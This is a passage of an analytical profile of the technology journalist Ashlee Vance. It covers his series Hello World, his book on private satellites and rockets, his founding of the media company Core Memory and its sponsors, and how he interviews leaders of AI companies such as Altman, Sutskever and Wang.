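Bloomberg introduced *Hello World* in 2016 under the headline "Goodbye, Silicon Valley. Hello World". The idea was that interesting technology comes from everywhere, and that a reporter who stays in California will miss most of it. In a typical episode, Vance visits one country, meets its inventors and tries out their inventions. *Ashlee Vance launches media startup Core Memory* (Smith, 2025) lists Texas, Nigeria and Kyrgyzstan among the destinations, and lab-grown meat and robots among the subjects.

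In *The Rise of AI* (2018), Vance goes to Canada to find out why so much of modern artificial intelligence began there. He talks to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who kept working on neural networks, software that learns from examples, for years while most of their colleagues thought the idea was hopeless. Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, makes a synthetic copy of his voice. The episode introduces the subject clearly, and it came out more than four years before ChatGPT brought AI wide public interest.

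While filming in Chile, Vance took part in a ceremony with kambo, a poison from the skin of a tree frog. A shaman burned small holes in his arm and put the poison in. Vance told Raskin that his face swelled until he could barely see, and that he could follow the sound of a single bee around the farm with his eyes shut. Then he slept for four hours. He called it the most therapeutic thing he had ever experienced, though his anecdote is not evidence that kambo helps anyone.

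Raskin compared the show to the chef Anthony Bourdain's travel programmes, and Vance accepted the comparison but said his was a smaller version. He filmed for four or five months at a time, covering two countries a month and spending about 20 days of each month away from home. Colleagues thought he was on a "boondoggle", but he remembers incredibly long days. The schedule also explains why the series is better at introducing inventors than at judging their work. With ten days or so in each country, Vance could meet inventors and enjoy their machines, but he could not check their claims with 200 other people, as he had done with Musk.

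The series received an Emmy nomination on 25 July 2017. *Nominees for the 38th Annual News & Documentary Emmy Awards Announced* (2017), from NATAS, the American television academy, states that the awards covered programmes distributed during 2016, which is probably why some accounts date the nomination to that year. It lists one nomination for Bloomberg Television, presumably this one. NATAS's *The National Academy of Television Arts and Sciences Announces Winners* (2017) shows no prize for Bloomberg in October. The Webby Awards' *Hello World* (2017) records another nomination, in the travel and lifestyle category.

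The size of the audience for *Hello World* is harder to establish. According to the notes to McKenzie's interview, Vance says the show drew about 10,000 times the audience of anything else Bloomberg showed. Bloomberg has not confirmed this, and the number is surely a joke or an exaggeration.

### *When the Heavens Went on Sale*

Vance's second big book, which he spent five years reporting, came out in May 2023 and became a bestseller. It begins with SpaceX's small Falcon 1, which in September 2008 became the first privately developed liquid-fuelled rocket to reach orbit. Vance argues that this success encouraged many engineers and investors to try something similar, and that they have turned low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometres overhead, from government territory into a place of business.

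Two changes made this possible. The first was smaller, cheaper satellites. A traditional satellite could be as big as a bus and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so its builders used hardened parts and tested everything for years. Planet Labs, founded in 2010 by three engineers from NASA's Ames research centre, built satellites about the size of a shoebox out of ordinary electronics. If a few failed, it could afford to replace them. With enough satellites in orbit, Planet could photograph nearly all of the Earth's land every day.

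The second change was in rockets. Small satellites usually travelled as extra cargo on a large rocket, which left when its main customer was ready and went where that customer wanted. Rocket Lab, Astra and Firefly wanted to build small rockets that would fly often and take small satellites directly to the orbits they needed.

Vance tells this history through the founders, and he got very close to them. For Rocket Lab, he took a road trip to retrace the life of Peter Beck, an engineer without a university degree from Invercargill, in the far south of New Zealand. Astra let him into its factory in Alameda, California, while it was still avoiding the press, and he introduced the company to the public in Businessweek in February 2020. Max Polyakov, a Ukrainian software entrepreneur, rescued Firefly with his own money after it went bankrupt. He sold his stake in 2022, after pressure from the American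 government.

Vance's argument has held up better for satellites than for rockets. In January 2021 one large SpaceX rocket carried 143 small satellites into orbit, 48 of them Planet's, and SpaceX has sold cheap shared rides ever since. A small rocket can still let a customer choose its own timetable and orbit, but that business has turned out narrower than the founders hoped. The four companies have fared very differently.

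Rocket Lab has had the most success with small rockets. Its Electron first reached orbit in January 2018 and flew 21 times in 2025, but the company earns more from building spacecraft and their parts than from launches. It has also been developing a much larger rocket, Neutron, which did not make its first flight in 2025 as planned. Planet went public in December 2021, lost most of its value over the next three years, and recovered strongly in 2025 as governments bought more of its images and satellites.

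Vance's book ends with Firefly's future in doubt. But on 2 March 2025 the company's Blue Ghost lander touched down upright on the Moon, the first fully successful landing there by a private company, and in August the company sold shares to the public. Its rocket, Alpha, has an uneven record, including a failed flight in April 2025 and a booster that exploded during a ground test that September.

Astra came closest to disaster. In August 2021 one of its rockets lost an engine at lift-off and slid sideways across the launch site before it began to climb. Astra reached orbit that November and again in March 2022, but other launches failed and the company abandoned that model of rocket. The 2021 deal that took Astra public had valued it at about $2.1 billion. In July 2024 its founders, Chris Kemp and Adam London, bought it back for 50 cents a share, which valued it at about $11 million.

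That same month HBO released *Wild Wild Space*, a documentary that Ross Kauffman directed and Vance helped to produce. It follows Kemp, Beck and Planet's Will Marshall, and much of its drama comes from the rivalry between Astra and Rocket Lab. Vance had been shooting it while he reported the book, so viewers can see some of what he describes in print. Kemp's confidence is more poignant on screen to viewers who know how far Astra's share price fell.

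Raskin asked Vance in 2024 whether he had become friends with any of his subjects. "You're not really supposed to," Vance said, and then asked what anyone would expect after "10,000 hours with people over five years". The number can't be literal, since he would have had to spend 40 hours a week with them while also making a television series. He conceded that he gets to know these people far better than a reporter at a desk would, and that this makes the job "tricky".

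## Why did he leave Bloomberg to found Core Memory, and how does he cover AI?

Vance announced Core Memory on 12 January 2025, eleven days after *Don't Die* came out on Netflix. In a launch statement quoted in *Bloomberg's Vance starting sci tech media company* (Roush, 2025), he promised to approach technology "with an open mind and unyielding curiosity". He had no obvious quarrel with Bloomberg. A year later he told McKenzie, a co-founder of Substack, which hosts his newsletter, that he had probably had the best job in media and found it hard to give up. But he had always done books and documentaries on the side, and he wished he had started a company much sooner. On Substack he could publish a story and see readers respond and money come in, which he called "totally different to a paycheck". Since both men had a stake in Substack's success, neither had much reason to discuss its drawbacks.

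Smith suggested that film rights were another motive. Under American copyright law, an employer normally owns what its staff write for their job. Anyone can use the facts in a magazine article, but a studio that wants to adapt the article itself usually has to buy the rights from the publisher. Smith writes that publishers have spent a decade tightening their control over these rights, so a reporter who can get films made has more reason to leave. This fits Vance well, since he had already produced films for HBO and Netflix about people he covered for Bloomberg, and had sold the movie rights to his book on OpenAI before Core Memory existed. But he didn't mention rights when he explained his decision to McKenzie. He now employs writers, and does not appear to have said whether they keep the film rights to their stories.

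### What Core Memory makes, and who pays for it

Vance's original plan, as he described it to Smith, was to direct a documentary on brain-computer interfaces and make two YouTube series: a talk show that would begin with brain science and a programme about manufacturing in all its "gory, beautiful detail". These would resemble *Hello World* without the travel budget. By March 2025, according to TBPN Digest, he was also talking about making 20 to 30 episodes on single companies and two full documentary seasons within the year.

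The podcast has been Core Memory's steadiest product, with Vance releasing about one episode a week. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Core Memory* dates the ninth episode, with the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak, to 13 March 2025. Hodak returned in June 2026 for the 77th, the first recorded in front of an audience.

He has also hired staff, including Kylie Robison, who joined in December 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Robison joins Vance's Core Media*). She had been a senior correspondent at Wired, led The Verge's AI coverage and written a Fortune cover story on OpenAI, so she brought her own sources. She now hosts many of the podcasts with him. When Vance spoke to McKenzie in January 2026, the company had writers, producers, editors, a social media team and three senior managers. By mid-2026, Reletter's *Core Memory* listed 147 issues of the newsletter and four writers (Vance,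 Robison, Eryney Marrogi and Ryder Kimball).

The newsletter had 15,000 subscribers in March 2025 and "thousands" of paying ones the following year, according to McKenzie's notes from that year. Vance told McKenzie that from the first month his stories drew six, seven or eight times as many readers as they had at Bloomberg. He had seen Bloomberg's figures but hasn't published them. If about 15,000 people were reading each story, his typical Bloomberg article would have reached around 2,000. That sounds low for a writer whose feature on Bryan Johnson drew worldwide attention, but it may be true of an ordinary article behind Bloomberg's paywall.

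Core Memory offers free and paid subscriptions, and its podcast has sponsors. The most prominent is Brex, which sells corporate cards and accounting software to start-ups. SendCutSend, which cuts metal parts to order, sponsors many episodes, and E1 Ventures, which invests in start-ups, sponsored the April 2026 episode with OpenAI's founders. Core Memory names its sponsors in the episode notes. It has not published its revenue, so outsiders can't tell whether it depends more on readers or on sponsors.

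Documentaries are the riskiest part of the business. TBPN Digest's *Ashlee Vance on robot fight documentaries, the brutal economics of streaming docs* (2026) reports that Netflix and its rivals have stopped overpaying and cap most budgets at about $2 million, which makes long, critical films about technology companies hard to fund. Vance responds by making films cheaply for YouTube. He was shooting one about robot fights in San Francisco and planned to release it a chapter at a time as the sport developed, instead of selling it to a single streamer.

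Vance is also paying for a documentary about Neuralink through Core Memory. He had followed Neuralink for years. In *Elon Musk's Brain Implant Startup Is Ready to Start Surgery*, Vance (2023) reported for Bloomberg that it was looking for its first human volunteer. The story's introduction raised the question of whether Musk was the person "we want messing with our heads". According to McKenzie's notes, Vance has had exclusive access to Neuralink and the documentary is upcoming. It does not appear to have a release date. Because he is paying for it himself, no streamer can tell him what to cut, but Neuralink still decides what he can film.

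### The quarrel with the technology press

Vance has a low opinion of how other reporters cover technology. He told Smith that much of what he read in the mainstream press "feels like activism to me". A month later Mark Yarm, of the newsletter Depth Perception, asked whom he had in mind. In his answer, published in Roush (2025), *Vance on what's wrong with tech coverage*, Vance named The New York Times, The Washington Post and, to a degree, Bloomberg, and was a little less critical of The Wall Street Journal. He said journalists had probably been softer on technology companies for years than on politicians and other businesses, and too soft. Around the 2016 election they turned against Facebook and the internet, and he thinks "the pendulum has just swung back too far". To him, Times reporters don't seem interested in what they write about, and most stories seem to start from hostility.

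The first half of this is hard to dispute, but the second is harder to test because Vance named newspapers and no articles. A reporter can also become hostile because of what he finds, and Vance seems to accept this in practice. In May 2026 he interviewed Theo Baker, who as a first-year student at Stanford ignored warnings to leave a story alone and exposed errors in research papers linked to the university's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who resigned. Vance called Baker's book about it "fantastic". So he doesn't object to journalism that forces powerful people out of their jobs, and his complaint may instead be about reporters who find technology boring.

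But curiosity has its own failings, and some of them appear in *Core Memory*. In June 2026, Vance introduced Jacob Kimmel, whose company NewLimit is trying to reverse ageing in cells, as a man who "might have cured the hangover and liver disease". A few lines later, Vance notes that the results were in mice and that a human trial was due the next year, and the episode has a segment on answering sceptics. The line is more or less a joke, but a reporter at one of the newspapers he criticises would have been unlikely to open with it, and that caution would have served readers better.

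He also told McKenzie about haggling with somebody who wanted a story to run in the Times or Bloomberg because a famous name would help the company show up in job seekers' searches. Vance thought this was foolish. He tells such people that he has "collected all the world's people that you actually care about into one spot". This pitch is probably effective, but he is offering a useful audience to the company he is writing about.

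Core Memory's sponsors include Brex and E1 Ventures. There is no evidence that either has ever changed a story, and newspapers also take advertising from technology companies, but a large newspaper has separate staff to sell it. At Core Memory, the notes under the interviews include the line "We run on Brex and so should you", and Brex lent its headquarters for the live recording with Hodak. One recurring advertisement describes the team going to a telescope ranch in Texas and obtaining a nebula in Brex's honour. Core Memory also made a video about Starfront Observatories, which is probably the same ranch. These ties matter little for a film about telescopes, but they could matter a good deal for a story about a start-up that E1 Ventures had backed.

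In *OpenAI #16* (2026), thezvi noted that OpenAI had bought TBPN, a daily talk show on which Vance had been a guest. The same post discusses Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which ran under a headline asking whether he could be trusted. Thezvi found the article mostly fair. Vance would have had much more to lose by writing it, because he was still working on a book that depended on Altman's cooperation.

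### Reporting on the AI companies

Much of Vance's AI reporting follows people involved in the OpenAI board's firing of Altman in November 2023 and his return within days. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had voted to remove him. In June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI, Vance broke the news in Bloomberg that Sutskever had founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

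Vance got Sutskever to explain that by "safe" he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety, as opposed to the work of "trust and safety" departments that remove abusive posts from websites. Sutskever said that, at the least, the system should not harm humanity on a large scale, and that he had some approaches in mind. Vance also reported that Sutskever would not name his investors. The article was a short announcement of a company that had barely started, but the company's whole product was a promise of safety, and the article doesn't explain what Sutskever's approaches were or how anyone outside the company could check that they had worked.

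Core Memory's first big AI story, in March 2025, was about Softmax, a company founded by Emmett Shear, whom OpenAI's board had made interim chief executive during the crisis. The Slack message announcing his appointment is among the court exhibits collected on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models. Softmax works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people would want. Most companies train a model to follow rules and human preferences. Shear thinks this kind of control will fail once the systems are clever enough, and he wants AI agents to learn to cooperate the way cells do in a body. His researchers put many simple agents in a simulated world and study how they come to work together. The idea is attractive, and Vance covered it early, but agents could learn to cooperate very well with one another and still not care what happens to people.

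Jerry Tworek's interview was more about research than safety. Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees, and worked on the technology that lets models reason through a problem before answering. According to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), his resignation on 5 January stunned "world+dog", an old Register phrase that Vance evidently still uses. He was in the studio within days. He said OpenAI and the other large AI companies had become too conservative for risky, pioneering work. Most public criticism of these companies is that they are reckless, so it was useful to hear the opposite complaint from someone who had just left one.

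The interview with Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came out on 21 April 2026. It was their first media podcast together, and it is the best example of how Vance handles powerful guests on AI. Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026) lists safety among the subjects, along with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and "the Mythos thing". Anthropic had just restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, saying it was dangerously good at hacking.

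Altman treated this as salesmanship. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes his description of Anthropic telling customers it has built a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for a hundred million dollars". He preferred to release models gradually and add protections in stages. His line works as a criticism of marketing, but it doesn't settle whether the model was dangerous. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws and a less certain gain in finding them, so Altman was at most partly right. Neither Core Memory's notes nor The AI Corner's summary records Vance or Robison asking him what OpenAI would do with a model that had the same abilities.

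Something similar happened with the history of OpenAI. Brockman told them that the break with Musk came when Musk demanded absolute control of the company. The documents support him. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a September 2017 email in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they feared he would end up with "unilateral absolute control" of artificial general intelligence. But in the same email they told Altman, "We haven't been able to fully trust your judgements", and asked why being chief executive mattered so much to him. The email had been public since November 2024, and it was an obvious thing to raise with Altman and Brockman both in the room, but The AI Corner's account doesn't mention anyone raising it.

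Vance did better on economics and factories. According to the notes, he "pressed" the two men on American manufacturing, and Altman answered that OpenAI would go as far as making its own actuators, the motors that move a robot's joints. The hosts also asked about a permanent underclass. Altman described one future in which everybody feels ten times richer but there are perhaps ten trillionaires, and another with less wealth and less inequality. Brockman hoped for a third, in which everyone has access to computing power. Altman might not have given such revealing answers to an interviewer he distrusted.

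In May Vance had the first interview with Alexandr Wang since Meta hired him to rescue its AI effort. Vance's notes list Wang's quarrel with Altman, the enormous pay packages, the soup that Mark Zuckerberg delivered to recruits, and whether Meta could catch up, but not safety. Vance wrote that Wang "tried his best to convince us". Nine days later he and Robison discussed the interview on the podcast without Wang. They said Wang had seemed nervous, and wondered why Meta's model was so underwhelming when the company had endless computing power and people such as Gross, who had by then left Safe Superintelligence. Their discussion was franker than the introduction to the interview.

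Hannu Rajaniemi, a Finnish science fiction writer who appeared later that month, came closest of the guests to making AI risk his main subject. His company, Red Queen Bio, tries to anticipate how a malicious person or an out-of-control AI system might create a biological weapon, and to develop defences first. Vance's notes explain this clearly but do not mention that OpenAI led the company's first funding round in November 2025. OpenAI may be right to fund protection against the misuse of AI, but listeners ought to know about the investment, especially when the host is writing a book about OpenAI.

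### The OpenAI book and the texts with Altman

Random House bought the book in January 2024, two months after the board fired Altman. Publishers Weekly's *Vance Explores Open AI at Random House* reported that the book would draw on "exclusive access" to OpenAI and Altman and follow the company's attempt to build artificial general intelligence. Headline bought the British rights, and Vance told The Bookseller that it was "the chance of a lifetime". In 2025 Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had cooperated with only two books, Vance's and Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, and that Vance was the only author it had let into meetings. The access seems real, though Hagey also had some.

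The book still does not appear to have a title or a publication date. *Empire of AI* (Hao, 2025), a critical history of OpenAI published without the company's cooperation, has already won the National Book Critics Circle Award. The trial of Musk's lawsuit then made years of private emails, messages and financial records public. Vance will have seen things in those meetings that are not in any court exhibit, but he can no longer be the first to report much of the rest.

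Vance's own messages may be part of the evidence. Core Memory's notes for 22 May 2026 mention "Ashlee's texts with Sam Altman being part of discovery?!" Discovery is the stage before a trial when each side has to hand over documents the other asks for, most of which never reach the jury. The Verge's list of exhibits, which runs to 1 May, describes dozens of emails and texts and includes none with Vance. The list isn't conclusive, because lawyers introduced more messages after that, including several on 6 May. Most likely, Altman's side handed over the texts and nobody used them in court, but for now the only source for the claim is Vance's own podcast. If the claim is true, it shows a weakness in the protection reporters rely on, because a journalist can often refuse to give up his notes but can do little to protect the copies of messages on his source's phone.

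The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Vance was by then in a delicate position because his film depended on Musk's company and his book on the man Musk was suing.

### What he thinks about AI

Vance has changed his mind about neural networks at least once. He told Raskin in early 2024 that when people first talked about them, he "just thought it was such bullshit", because calling a simple calculating unit a neuron does not make it one. He was right about the biology, but that gave him little basis for judging what the networks could do. As they grew, he came to think they did not exactly mimic the brain and were "almost a different kind of intelligence". He also expected research on AI and brain implants to show that people are more like machines than they would like to believe.

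Vance told Raskin that he doesn't use AI to write because writing is the part he loves most. In April 2026 he complained to Altman and Brockman that he had been promised good writing by now and that "there is no soul" in what the models produce. Brockman replied that it's easy to reward a model for a good proof because a proof is either right or wrong, but nobody can grade prose as reliably.

By May 2026 Vance was more confused by AI than by anything else he had covered, according to the notes to his podcast with Robison. The predicted Wall Street crash hadn't come, the models kept improving, and AI companies' valuations still made no sense to him. Robison's generation seemed to hate AI, and the two argued over whether misinformation was to blame or people had good reason to be angry about jobs and data centres.

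Vance does not appear to have taken a public position on how dangerous AI is or how governments should regulate it. In his Musk biography, he was impatient with Musk's "doom-and-gloom talk" about robots. Eleven years later, he introduced Rajaniemi as someone who had "come to terrify and then perhaps comfort you", which is more sympathetic to such fears but doesn't make clear whether he shares them.
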